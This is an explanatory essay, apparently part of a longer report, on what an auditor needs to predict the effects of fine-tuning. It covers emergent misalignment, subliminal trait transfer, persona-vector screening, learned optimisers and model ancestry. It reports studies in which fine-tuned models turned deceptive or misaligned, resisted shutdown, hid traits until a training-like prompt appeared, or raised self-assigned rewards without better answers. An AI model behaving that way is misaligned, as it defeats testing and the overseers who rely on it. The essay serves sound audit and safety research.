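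A dataset can also have an effect on one model that it could not have on another. In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 120 examples, the share of misaligned answers had fallen to zero. An ordinary GPT-4o has no such misalignment for the secure code to remove.

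Results are just as uneven in other model families. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became clearly deceptive when harmful examples made up 2% of the data, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so only at about 30%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

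Drake and Eberstadt kept the starting model fixed and changed the method. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, once with a low-rank adapter and once with full fine-tuning, using the same data and prompt format. They then sampled 800 answers to eight questions from each model. The adapter version gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and the fully fine-tuned version 0.3%. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, however, produced rates above 20%, so it was not generally safer. The two methods also used different step sizes, the study covers only one model family, and some results come from single runs, so the exact rates matter less than the reversal between the two datasets.

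Even the format of the training data affects how much misalignment fine-tuning causes. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as short computer functions that returned the same content, and rewrote insecure code as advice. The code versions caused less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%.

Researchers disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a prompt. They found a pattern that is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions less so. They suggest that fine-tuning amplifies a "toxic persona" that the model had already learned in pre-training.

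Li and colleagues reject this account. They found that the internal directions associated with misalignment were similar between a model trained on medical advice and one trained on financial advice (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but unrelated between models trained on medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). They explain the effect as ordinary generalisation to prompts that the starting model represents similarly to the training prompts. On either account, the outcome depends on the starting model's existing internals, so a reader cannot determine it from the dataset alone.

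### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader of the training data could notice that the answers were wrong. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a trait can also pass between models through data with no visible connection to it, and called this subliminal learning.

In the procedure Nief and colleagues describe, a researcher uses a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text) to tell a "teacher" model to love cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researcher discards any response that contains anything else, keeps 10,000 of the rest and fine-tunes a "student" model on them without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student outputs "cat" more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B. They did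 not find it when the teacher and student came from different base models.

Their explanation is a short argument about gradients. Let teacher and student begin with the same weights, and let the teacher's training move its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then changes by about JΔ, where J is a table of slopes showing how much each output changes with each weight. The student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. That step is a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ, so its overlap with the teacher's own movement is a positive multiple of

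ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

This is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. If the teacher's output on the input has changed at all, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the input is about. The argument still holds if every mention of cats is removed from the data.

The two-weight model from the previous section shows the argument and its limits. It predicts a times the first input plus b times the second. The "trait" is its prediction for the input (0, 1), which equals b. Teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0), and training moves the teacher to (0, 1), raising its trait value from 0 to 1. The teacher now also predicts 1 on the unrelated input (1, 1). A student trained by gradient descent to match only this prediction ends at (0.5, 0.5), so its trait value is 0.5, half the teacher's.

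A student that starts at (3, 0) also has a trait value of 0, but the same example moves it to (2, −1), so its trait value falls to −1. If the student starts at (−1, 0), the example moves it to (0, 1), and it gains the whole trait. Transfer is therefore no longer guaranteed with a different start, but it can still happen by luck or for some other reason.

The argument assumes identical starting weights, small changes, a plain gradient step and a student that copies the teacher's exact numerical outputs. In most experiments, students instead train for many steps on sampled text, usually with an adapter. When a teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, its weights don't change at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Blank and colleagues, who found that such a prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns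 a similar vector. The argument makes transfer plausible, but we can't use it to predict how strong the transfer will be in practice.

Skills can transfer from teacher to student, as preferences can. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B teacher that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy. Students from the same base model trained on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. They gained 16.8 percentage points at letter counting, or 32.5 points when the adapters changed only the attention layers. A control student trained on the base model's answers gained nothing. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

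In the most thorough test so far, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. It had earlier seemed to be, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why it should be. Tang and colleagues paired small language models, mainly from the Pythia and OLMo families, that differed in their initial weights, in their training data or its order, or in both. They retrained two Pythia models so that only the initial weights differed. For each pairing, they trained many students on a biased teacher's numbers and matching control students on an unbiased model's numbers. They then counted how often a student's preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every control.

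| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
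| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All these rates are well above chance, so some transfer happens even between different architectures, but it is far weaker than transfer within one model. The strongest cross-model results in Pythia often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

The pattern changed when the student wrote the text itself and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. This transfer is easier to explain than the transfer through numbers, because the probabilities cover every word, including the names of animals. When Tang and colleagues left those names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply. Still, a reviewer can't rule out transfer just because the teacher and the student have different origins.

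Subliminal learning also depends on the fine-tuning recipe. Nief and colleagues found that transfer in Qwen2.5-7B rose and then fell as they increased the adapter's rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect vanished with full fine-tuning, so they called subliminal learning an artefact of adapters. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning and plain SGD in a Pythia model with 160 million weights, so adapters are not always necessary.

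The results also depended on the system prompt during use. A Qwen student trained at rank 32 under its default system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt. An auditor who tested it without the prompt could easily have missed the preference.

### How well one can predict the effects

Being able to predict a dataset's effect from the data alone would satisfy condition 2, and Ye and colleagues tested whether researchers could do this. They assembled 6,575 small datasets that looked fairly ordinary but changed at least one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. They then asked 21 machine learning researchers to read samples from 64 of the datasets and pick a behaviour that each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets changed several behaviours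 and any of them counted as correct.

A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86%. Much of its lead came from answering "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. When only the behaviour that each dataset targeted counted as correct, the model scored 57% and the researchers scored 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Ye and colleagues had looked for datasets with surprising effects, so people might do better on typical data.

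The same study also provides the best evidence for condition 2. Ye and colleagues had found the datasets using one small Qwen model, and then trained five other Qwen and Llama models on them. For 72% of the datasets, the behaviour became more common in all five. The share was 84% for datasets whose effect AI auditors had predicted and 53% for those that all the auditors had missed. The effects of fine-tuning are therefore often a property of the data, but less reliably so when they are hard to predict, which is when a reviewer most needs help. Ye and colleagues counted any statistically significant rise, however small, and some datasets did not reproduce their effect when the same model was trained on them again.

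Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, use the starting model as well as the data. To make one, a researcher runs the model with instructions to show a trait, such as being evil, then with instructions to show its opposite, and subtracts the second set of average activations from the first. To screen a dataset, the researcher measures how much the activations for each training response differ, along the vector, from those for the starting model's own responses. If the training responses average 3 on the "evil" vector and the model's own responses average 1, the difference of 2 is a warning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this catches some examples that ordinary content filters miss. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines such vectors with a gradient-based estimate of how each example affects the model, and finds the combination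 more accurate.

Both the vector and the comparison come from a particular starting model, so the screening has to be repeated for each new model. A related measure by Drake and Eberstadt correctly ranked four harmful datasets by how much misalignment they caused in Qwen2.5 models. This is encouraging, although a random ranking of four datasets would be correct one time in 24.

A different method predicts which prompts will show the side effects. Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the starting model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answers became after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of a dataset with a Qwen, Gemma or OLMo model. Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer that worked best, so predictions for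 a single prompt are probably worse. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted scores for single questions, using two Qwen2.5 models. The starting model's activations accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in those scores.

The most accurate way to predict how a fine-tuning method will affect a new model requires a trial run on that model. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models from four families on, for example, unsafe medical advice. They measured how often each model then gave unsafe answers about medicine and about other subjects, such as home repairs. After they rescaled the rates to spread out values near 0% and 100%, the results for all five models lay close to one line, so they could fit the line on four models and use it to predict the fifth model's rate on other subjects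 from its rate on medicine. The predictions typically explained 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery.

This partly supports condition 2, since the relationship between subjects carried over to new models even though the rates did not. One exception was OLMo-3-7B. After it was trained on dangerous sports advice, its unsafe medical answers rose much more slowly than those of the other models, with a slope of 0.16 compared with 0.39 to 0.66. Changing the step size, the weight decay or the adapter's rank mostly moved a model along its line. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice, so the model could learn the behaviour in one subject with less spread to others.

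### Changing the training prompt to limit side effects

In the experiment with insecure code, the misalignment disappeared if the users had asked for flawed code. Inoculation prompting makes use of this effect. During fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "write insecure code", and removes it before people use the model. This probably works because the instruction already accounts for the bad responses, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. When Drake and Eberstadt tried it on Qwen2.5 with insecure code, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0.0%.

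The technique also depends on the starting model. Developers can choose an instruction by checking how strongly it brings out the behaviour in that model before training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this check is not always reliable, because instructions that produced flattery at similar rates differed greatly in how well they worked. The technique also fails if the starting model doesn't follow the instruction, as happened with a Qwen 2 base model. In preliminary experiments, the protection weakened with longer training, and one model became more likely to cheat on tasks when told to.

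A fine-tuning method may also hide a behaviour instead of preventing it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites a finding by Riché and Warncke that a fixed training prompt can tie both wanted and unwanted traits to features of that prompt. A model might then pass its tests but misbehave when a user's prompt resembles the training prompt.

Intervening directly on the activations is not always safe either, because a safeguard that works for one dataset can make misalignment worse with another. When Drake and Eberstadt tried to steer a Qwen2.5 model away from the misaligned persona while training it on bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. The same happened in all three repeats.

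### What a reviewer of a fine-tuning dataset needs

A reviewer who has only the dataset can reject it for obviously harmful content, but to approve it, the reviewer also needs access to the weights, or at least the activations, of the exact checkpoint the developer will start from. A product name isn't enough, because earlier fine-tuning may have changed how that model will respond to the new data.

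The reviewer needs the training recipe along with the data, including whether the developer will use an adapter (and if so, its rank and which layers it applies to), the step size, the length of training and any system prompt. If a model generated any of the data, the reviewer should also know which model it was, what instructions it had and whether it shares a base with the model being trained, even if the text has been filtered.

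The best additional evidence is a small trial. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the intended starting model on the dataset and a second copy, with the same recipe, on harmless data of the same kind. The reviewer then compares both copies with the starting model on questions far from the subject of the training data, with and without the training prompt. Several repeats help separate the effect of the data from chance. If the developer later uses the dataset on a new base model, the first trial can guide what to look for, but the new model needs its own trial.

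## Checking whether the training rule was itself learned

A reviewer who has the dataset, the starting model and the training recipe can repeat a training run, but the recipe may include a part that someone trained earlier on other data. Condition 3 rules out such recipes. Gradient descent and Adam meet the condition, but learned optimisers, whose update rules are trained networks, do not.

Researchers call the training of a learning method meta-learning. They have used it to learn the starting weights, the update rule and the objective.

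### The inner and outer loops

Meta-learning runs one training process inside another. The inner loop is ordinary training, in which a learning method trains a model on one task. The outer loop repeats the inner loop on many tasks and adjusts the method so that later inner loops go better. Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Celo*, define a task as a source of data, a loss and a set of starting weights. If w stands for the model's weights and φ for the weights of a learned optimiser, the procedure is:

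1. Pick a task and set w to its starting weights.
2. Train the model for some number of steps. At each step, the optimiser takes in the gradients and running averages of past gradients, and outputs a change to w.
3. Score the run, usually by the average loss over all its steps and sometimes by the final loss.
4. Change φ to improve the score, then return to step 1.

When the outer loop ends, the developer freezes φ and uses the optimiser to train new models.

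Step 4 is the hardest because φ affects the score through every step of the inner run. Calculating the slope back through thousands of steps gives very noisy results. Many developers therefore use evolution strategies, which make small random changes to φ, run the inner loop with each altered version, and move φ towards the versions that scored better. For example, if raising one of the optimiser's weights by 0.01 lowers the model's loss from 2.0 to 1.9, and lowering it by 0.01 raises the loss to 2.1, the outer loop raises that weight.

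### A learned step size

The simplest learned rule has one learned number, the step size s. Suppose each task has the loss a(w − c)²/2, where c is the correct value of the weight w and a sets how steep the loss is. The gradient is a(w − c), so a gradient step of size s multiplies the error w − c by 1 − sa.

The outer loop has two tasks, one with a = 1 and one with a = 3. Both start at a distance of 1 from the right answer, and the inner loop is allowed one step. The average loss after that step is

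[(1 − s)² + 3(1 − 3s)²]/4

This is lowest at s = (1 + 9)/(1 + 27), or about 0.357. One step of this size reduces the average loss from 1 to about 0.11, so the learned rule does well on its training tasks.

On a new task with a = 6, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 6 × 0.357, or about −1.14. The weight jumps past the right answer each time and lands further away on the other side. After ten steps, the error is about 3.8 times as large as at the start. A person who knew that a was 6 could have chosen a step size of 1/6 and reached the answer in one step.

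The two old tasks caused this failure, so the new task's data can't explain it. If the old tasks had been a = 1 and a = 6, the best step size would have been about 0.171, which almost solves the new task in one step but leaves 83% of the error when a = 1. The learned step size also depends on the score used in the outer loop. With the original two tasks, minimising the squared distance from the right answer instead of the loss would have given a step size of 0.4.

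### Learned starting weights

An outer loop can also learn the starting weights and keep ordinary gradient descent as the training rule. The best-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017. It trains the starting weights so that, for each of many tasks, a few gradient steps lead to a low loss.

For example, suppose one task has a = 1 and c = 0, the other has a = 3 and c = 4, and the inner loop takes one step of size 0.25. Ordinary training on both tasks together would settle at w = 3, which minimizes the sum of the two losses. MAML would settle at w = 1. One step removes 75% of the error on the steep task (a = 3) but only 25% on the shallow one (a = 1), so it is better to start near the shallow task's answer. Before the step, the two losses add up to 14 at w = 1 and 6 at w = 3. After one step on each task, they add up to about 1.1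 and 2.6.

Almost all fine-tuning starts from learned weights, but pre-training normally selects those weights for how well the model performs before any further training. MAML selects them for how the model changes with further training, and the same idea can prepare a model to keep learning while it is in use. An auditor who tested the two starting models above without training them further would rank them in the wrong order as starting points for learning.

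### Learned optimisers

*Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) replaced the update formula with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next. The network beat general-purpose hand-designed optimisers on the tasks it was trained on and also worked on new tasks with a similar structure.

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to make a learned optimiser general by training it on far more tasks. These included training image classifiers, small language models and other learned optimisers. The outer loop used about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). VeLO uses a tiny network to compute the change to each of the model's weights, and a larger recurrent network to set up a version of the tiny one for each weight matrix.

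VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned step size on all 83 small test tasks that resembled its training tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. Its step sizes rose quickly at the start of a run and shrank towards the end, although nobody had programmed this schedule.

VeLO did much worse in conditions that its outer loop had not covered. When Metz and colleagues gave it a model that another optimiser had partly trained, the loss jumped at once, which is a serious limit for fine-tuning. VeLO's training tasks also included no reinforcement learning. When VeLO was used to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, the robot earned less reward than with Adam under one training method, and under another it learned only to stand still.

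In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues independently tested VeLO on four AlgoPerf tasks and found that it was not consistently better or faster than hand-designed optimisers with default settings. VeLO's developers had said that it needed no tuning, but the user must specify the number of training steps in advance. When Rezk and colleagues gave it the full number of steps, it reached the training target for predicting molecular properties but missed the one for predicting clicks on adverts. When they gave it 75% of that number, it missed the molecular target but reached the advert one.

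Later work ran the outer loop with much less compute. The 2025 Celo optimiser needed 24 GPU-hours. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) reduced this to 4.5 GPU-hours, using four sets of images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and runs of at most 2,000 steps. They then used the frozen optimiser to pre-train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times the size of the training tasks. They report that VeLO had failed on models with more than 600 million weights.

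The 1.3-billion-weight model reached a lower loss with Celo2 than with VeLO or a well-tuned AdamW. Moudgil and colleagues compared Celo2 with Muon only on a model with 124 million weights, where the final losses were nearly equal, at 3.3559 with Celo2 and 3.3564 with Muon. Celo2 needed a scaling factor borrowed from a version of Muon to match it, and without that factor its loss was 3.3679.

Celo2 probably carries over better than VeLO in part because less of it is learned. The developer still chooses the step size, which the outer loop learned in the one-weight example, and its schedule. AdamW updates some of the weights, such as those representing individual words. For the rest, a small network with two layers of eight nodes computes an update, and a hand-designed calculation taken from Muon then reshapes it.

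The outer loop also multiplies the weights in its training tasks by random factors between 0.001 and 1,000. In the one-weight example, replacing w with kw multiplies the steepness a by k², so this rescaling exposes the optimiser to a much wider range of tasks. Without the rescaling, the loss of a small test language model rose from 3.81 to 4.42.

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) improved Celo2 further. Its outer loop first trains the learned optimiser to imitate a hand-designed one, then gradually shifts to rewarding it for lowering the loss. The outer loop also restarts many inner runs from states saved late in training, because learned optimisers often fail at that stage. The improved Celo2 beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues report that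 their optimisers carry over to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones.

Their image experiments show another drawback of swapping optimisers. With the amount of random alteration to the training images that suited AdamW, the learned optimisers overfitted, meaning the classifiers did well on the training images but worse on new ones. The learned optimisers needed stronger alterations to reach their best accuracy, so a developer who replaces AdamW with a learned optimiser may also have to change the data handling.

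### How far large-scale training uses learned rules

Hand-designed optimisers still dominate in practice, according to Huang and colleagues. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes AdamW as the standard for language models and says that developers of some frontier models, including the Kimi K2 line, pre-train with Muon. People designed both optimisers, so as far as the public record shows, the update rules behind today's large language models meet condition 3.

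The line between designed and learned rules is blurry. A developer who tries ten step sizes and keeps the best one is running an outer loop by hand, and engineers kept using Adam because it had worked on their earlier networks. Lion, an optimiser that Chen and colleagues published in 2023, is an intermediate case, because a computer search found it but the result is a short formula that people can read. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a single search tested 30,000 candidate formulas. For an audit, how much a rule retains from earlier tasks and whether people can inspect it matter more than whether past results shaped it.

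Learned optimisers may also have been trained towards the wrong goal, since their outer loops usually reward a low training loss. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compared small language models pre-trained with Muon or AdamW, two hand-designed optimisers. Muon always gave the lower pre-training loss, but with enough pre-training data the AdamW models did better after fine-tuning, counting both what they learned and what they forgot. An outer loop that scored only pre-training loss would still have favoured Muon.

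### Learned objectives in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model called an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives rewards. The learning method has to turn those rewards into a loss that the optimiser can lower. People normally design this conversion, but an outer loop can learn part or all of it. For example, Goldie and colleagues describe a learned version of the penalty that discourages large changes to an agent's behaviour. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes an entire learned rule, including what the agent should predict.

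Google DeepMind scaled up this approach in DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). Each agent outputs probabilities for its next action, along with extra predictions that have no preset meaning. A separate meta-network takes in these outputs and the rewards, and sets a target for each output. Training moves the agent's outputs towards these targets. The outer loop runs many agents in different games and adjusts the meta-network so that they earn more reward.

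The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its targets are useless. DeepMind trained one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on those games plus 46 more varied environments. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matched or beat leading hand-designed methods on several benchmarks, including games that neither version had trained on. They had to study the finished rule to find out what its extra predictions meant. Some were forecasts of large rewards, and others of how random the agent's later actions would be.

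DiscoRL replaces the objective but not the optimiser. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), for example, used Adam to train agents with Disco103. The agents were small networks that read short lists of numbers instead of images, and they trained for 4 million steps, compared with 200 million in DeepMind's Atari tests. Under these conditions, Disco103 scored below DQN, a standard hand-designed method, on four of six tasks. This shows that DeepMind's results don't carry over to every kind of agent, but it doesn't contradict them.

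Gaspard also trained a new rule with the DiscoRL procedure, replacing the human-designed games with 16 artificial ones generated by random neural networks. Every artificial game had four actions, gave a reward at each step and ended after 128 steps. On groups of these games, the new rule closed 88% to 98% of the gap between random play and DQN. On all six human-designed tasks, it beat the untrained rule but fell short of DQN's average. In Space Invaders, three of five agents came close to DQN, and the other two did worse than agents trained with the untrained rule. Gaspard suggests that short games with a reward at every step may have given the rule too little practice with long-term planning. Gaspard did only one outer training run, so another might turn out better or worse.

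In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested how Disco103 works and where it stops working. Besides its fixed weights, the rule has a memory that carries over from one update to the next. In a simple game of catching a falling object, agents learned well when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, they learned well only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000.

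A memory from the wrong run can also lower an agent's score. Luo started new agents on very small rewards with a fixed memory from a run on very large rewards. Their average score was 0.02, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect. With a fixed memory from a run on similarly small rewards, the score was 0.93. When the mismatched memory could change during training, the score was 0.53. Two developers using identical Disco103 weights could therefore get very different agents if they started with different memories.

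Tuning may not remove such peculiarities. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compared Disco103 with a hand-designed method in tasks where an agent's partners change. Tuning step sizes and another setting over 432 runs did not clearly improve Disco103's results, and the paper attributes Disco103's distinctive behaviour to the rule itself.

### The separation one level up

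Someone who wants to keep the textbook picture can reply that a learned rule merely moves the separation up a level. The rule is itself a model, and an outer learning method B produced its weights from a set of training tasks T:

φ = B(T)

w = A(D; φ)

The second line is the earlier formula for training a model on data D, with the rule's weights written out. Goldie and colleagues draw the same distinction between a learned algorithm and the algorithm that learns it. The chain usually ends after one more step, because people designed the outer method. Huang and colleagues, for instance, trained their learned optimisers with AdamW.

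This reply is correct about storing and studying a rule. A frozen rule is a file that people can copy, replace and test independently of any particular model. DeepMind released the weights of Disco103, so outside researchers could examine it with their own agents.

But the final model still depends on the earlier tasks. Combining the two lines gives w = A(D; B(T)), so T affects w even if nobody lists it as training data. In the one-weight example, two developers could train on the same task, with a = 6, from the same starting weight. Training would diverge for the developer whose step size came from tasks with a = 1 and 3, while the developer whose step size came from tasks with a = 1 and 6 would almost solve the task in one step.

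How much of T can reach the final model depends on the size of the rule. The network design that Celo2 builds on has only 197 weights, so it could hardly store recognisable training images, but it can still retain a tendency to take steps that suit some tasks and not others. VeLO's networks are much larger and can store more information from T.

The earlier conditions also apply at the upper level. Huang and colleagues found that the final performance of their learned optimisers depended on which hand-designed optimiser they had imitated first. Imitating Adam worked best for a design that treats each weight separately, and imitating Muon worked best for Celo2.

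In *Gradient Descent*, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) built chains of optimisers in which each level tunes the settings of the one below, and found that longer chains were much less sensitive to the settings at the top. This is good evidence that a developer need not tune every level perfectly, but it doesn't address the choice of tasks. The step size of 0.357 is the best for its two tasks, whichever optimiser finds it, and it still fails when a = 6.

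The reply also depends on the rule being frozen. While DiscoRL's outer loop is running, the meta-network and the agents change together. An agent saved then has learned under a series of different rules, so no single file of rule weights would describe how it was trained.

### What to add to the audit record

If a developer trained a model with AdamW, the auditor can record the update rule as a formula and a few settings, but must record a learned rule in more detail.

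| Item | What the developer should supply | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's weights | The exact file, any memory carried over from earlier runs, and the hand-designed parts around the rule | Disco103 gave very different agents depending on its memory, and Celo2 still needs a step size chosen by the developer |
| The rule's training tasks | The data, model types, starting weights and run lengths in the outer loop, any random changes to the tasks, and the score that the outer loop improved | VeLO did badly on partly trained models and reinforcement learning, which its outer loop had not covered |
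| The failure range | Tests that show where training with the rule stops working | Training in the one-weight example diverges when a is above 5.6 |

In that example, the failure range can be calculated from the rule. A step of size s shrinks the error only if a is below 2/s, so a step size of 0.357 works only when a is below about 5.6. No such formula exists for a rule that contains a neural network, and Metz and colleagues say that learned optimisers are often harder to understand than hand-designed ones. The developer therefore has to find the range by experiment, changing one condition at a time until training fails. Useful conditions to vary are the size of the model, the length of the run, the starting weights and the scale of the loss or reward.

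Luo's tests are a good example to follow, and they also show how easy it is to credit a rule with an effect that has another cause. When Luo reversed the controls partway through training, Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN. But the two methods stored different amounts of past experience, and once Luo gave them equal storage, DQN did slightly better. A failure test that compares two rules should therefore handle data the same way for both.

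The auditor can then check whether the planned training run falls inside the tested range. A small trial isn't enough if the final model will be much larger, since the improved Celo2 beat Muon on two small language models but lost to it on a larger one. Even if training finishes normally, the model may behave differently from one trained with a familiar optimiser. The developer can check for this by comparing predictions as in the test of condition 1, with AdamW as the second optimiser.

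## Tracing the models that helped to make the model

People wrote the optimisers used to train today's large language models, so that part of the learning method meets condition 3. But the learning method also includes the training data and the objective, and developers now use trained models to produce both. A model that selects the data, writes the example answers or assigns the scores affects the final weights, yet an auditor who receives only the finished file will not find that model in it.

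A model's ancestors are all the previously trained models that affected its weights. A starting model provides its own weights, while other ancestors provide only text, labels or scores.

### Where trained models enter a language-model pipeline

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the Olmo 3 family of language models in November 2025, along with the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes how Ai2 made Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

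Pre-training used about 6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), far more than people could read, so Ai2 used small trained classifiers to sort web pages by topic and quality. Such a filter can change what a model learns even though it writes no text. Suppose 10% of a collection is about medicine, and a filter scores the dry style of the medical pages as low quality. If it keeps a quarter of those pages and half of the others, the medical share falls to about 5%.

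The pre-training data also included scientific PDFs, which Ai2 converted to text with its model olmOCR. Ai2 made the first version of olmOCR by fine-tuning Qwen2-VL, an Alibaba model that can read images, on pages transcribed by OpenAI's GPT-4o. If GPT-4o tended to misread a certain kind of table, the same mistake could reach Olmo 3 through olmOCR.

After the main pre-training, Ai2 trained the model on a smaller, more selective mixture that included synthetic data, meaning text written by models. Some of it was mathematics text that Alibaba's Qwen3 models had rewritten.

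The next stage was distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Ai2 fine-tuned Olmo 3 on worked reasoning from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. In another form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. If a sentence in the training data continues with "doctor", ordinary training treats only "doctor" as right. A teacher might give "doctor" 70%, "nurse" 25% and "surgeon" 5%, so the student also learns to treat "nurse" as five times as likely as "surgeon". The student learns these probabilities whether or not they are correct, and a teacher's traits can even pass to the student through data with no visible connection to those traits.

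Ai2 then trained Olmo 3 on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It took the better answers from Qwen3 32B and the worse ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model usually does better. Qwen3 0.6B is therefore also an ancestor of Olmo 3, although Olmo 3 learned to avoid its answers.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which Olmo 3 wrote several attempts at each problem. Programs checked the mathematics and ran tests on the code, but they could not score open-ended conversation, so Qwen3 32B scored it.

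### How scores and practice attempts shape a model

Many developers train a separate reward model to supply the scores. They collect pairs of answers, ask people which one they prefer, and train a network to give each answer a score r that predicts those choices. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that A is preferred is about 73%. After this training, the developer freezes the reward model and uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses.

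A slight preference among the raters can have a large effect at this point. If they choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices scores the longer answer about 0.4 higher. The language model can then raise its score on every prompt by writing more.

With AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons instead of people, which is cheaper but adds another model to trace. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals researchers use to decide whether a model has improved, from formal proof checkers as the most reliable to a model's assessment of its own work as the least. The survey found that self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where none can. Systems that reward themselves may learn to score higher by their own judgment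 without giving better answers.

Practice attempts make the current model part of its own learning method. If two of eight attempts at a problem are right, the optimiser makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight fail, they get the same score, and under the common method of comparing attempts with each other the problem teaches the model nothing. The training data therefore depend on the current weights:

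w_next = A(D(w_now), w_now)

Each checkpoint contributes both its weights and the text it generates to the next. An auditor who wants to know why a model never learned some skill may need the model's attempts from the training run, because the list of problems doesn't show which ones the model could learn from.

### A family tree for Olmo 3 Think

The tree below puts each ancestor next to what it contributed.

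```
Olmo 3 Think
|
|-- Starting weights: Olmo 3 Base
|   |-- Choice of web pages: small classifiers
|   |-- Text of scientific PDFs: olmOCR
|   |   |-- Starting weights: Qwen2-VL
|   |   `-- Example transcripts: GPT-4o
|   `-- Rewritten mathematics text: Qwen3 models
|
|-- Example reasoning: QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1
|
|-- Pairs of answers
|   |-- Better answers: Qwen3 32B
|   `-- Worse answers: Qwen3 0.6B
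|
`-- Practice attempts: earlier checkpoints of Olmo 3 Think
    `-- Scores for open-ended answers: Qwen3 32B
```

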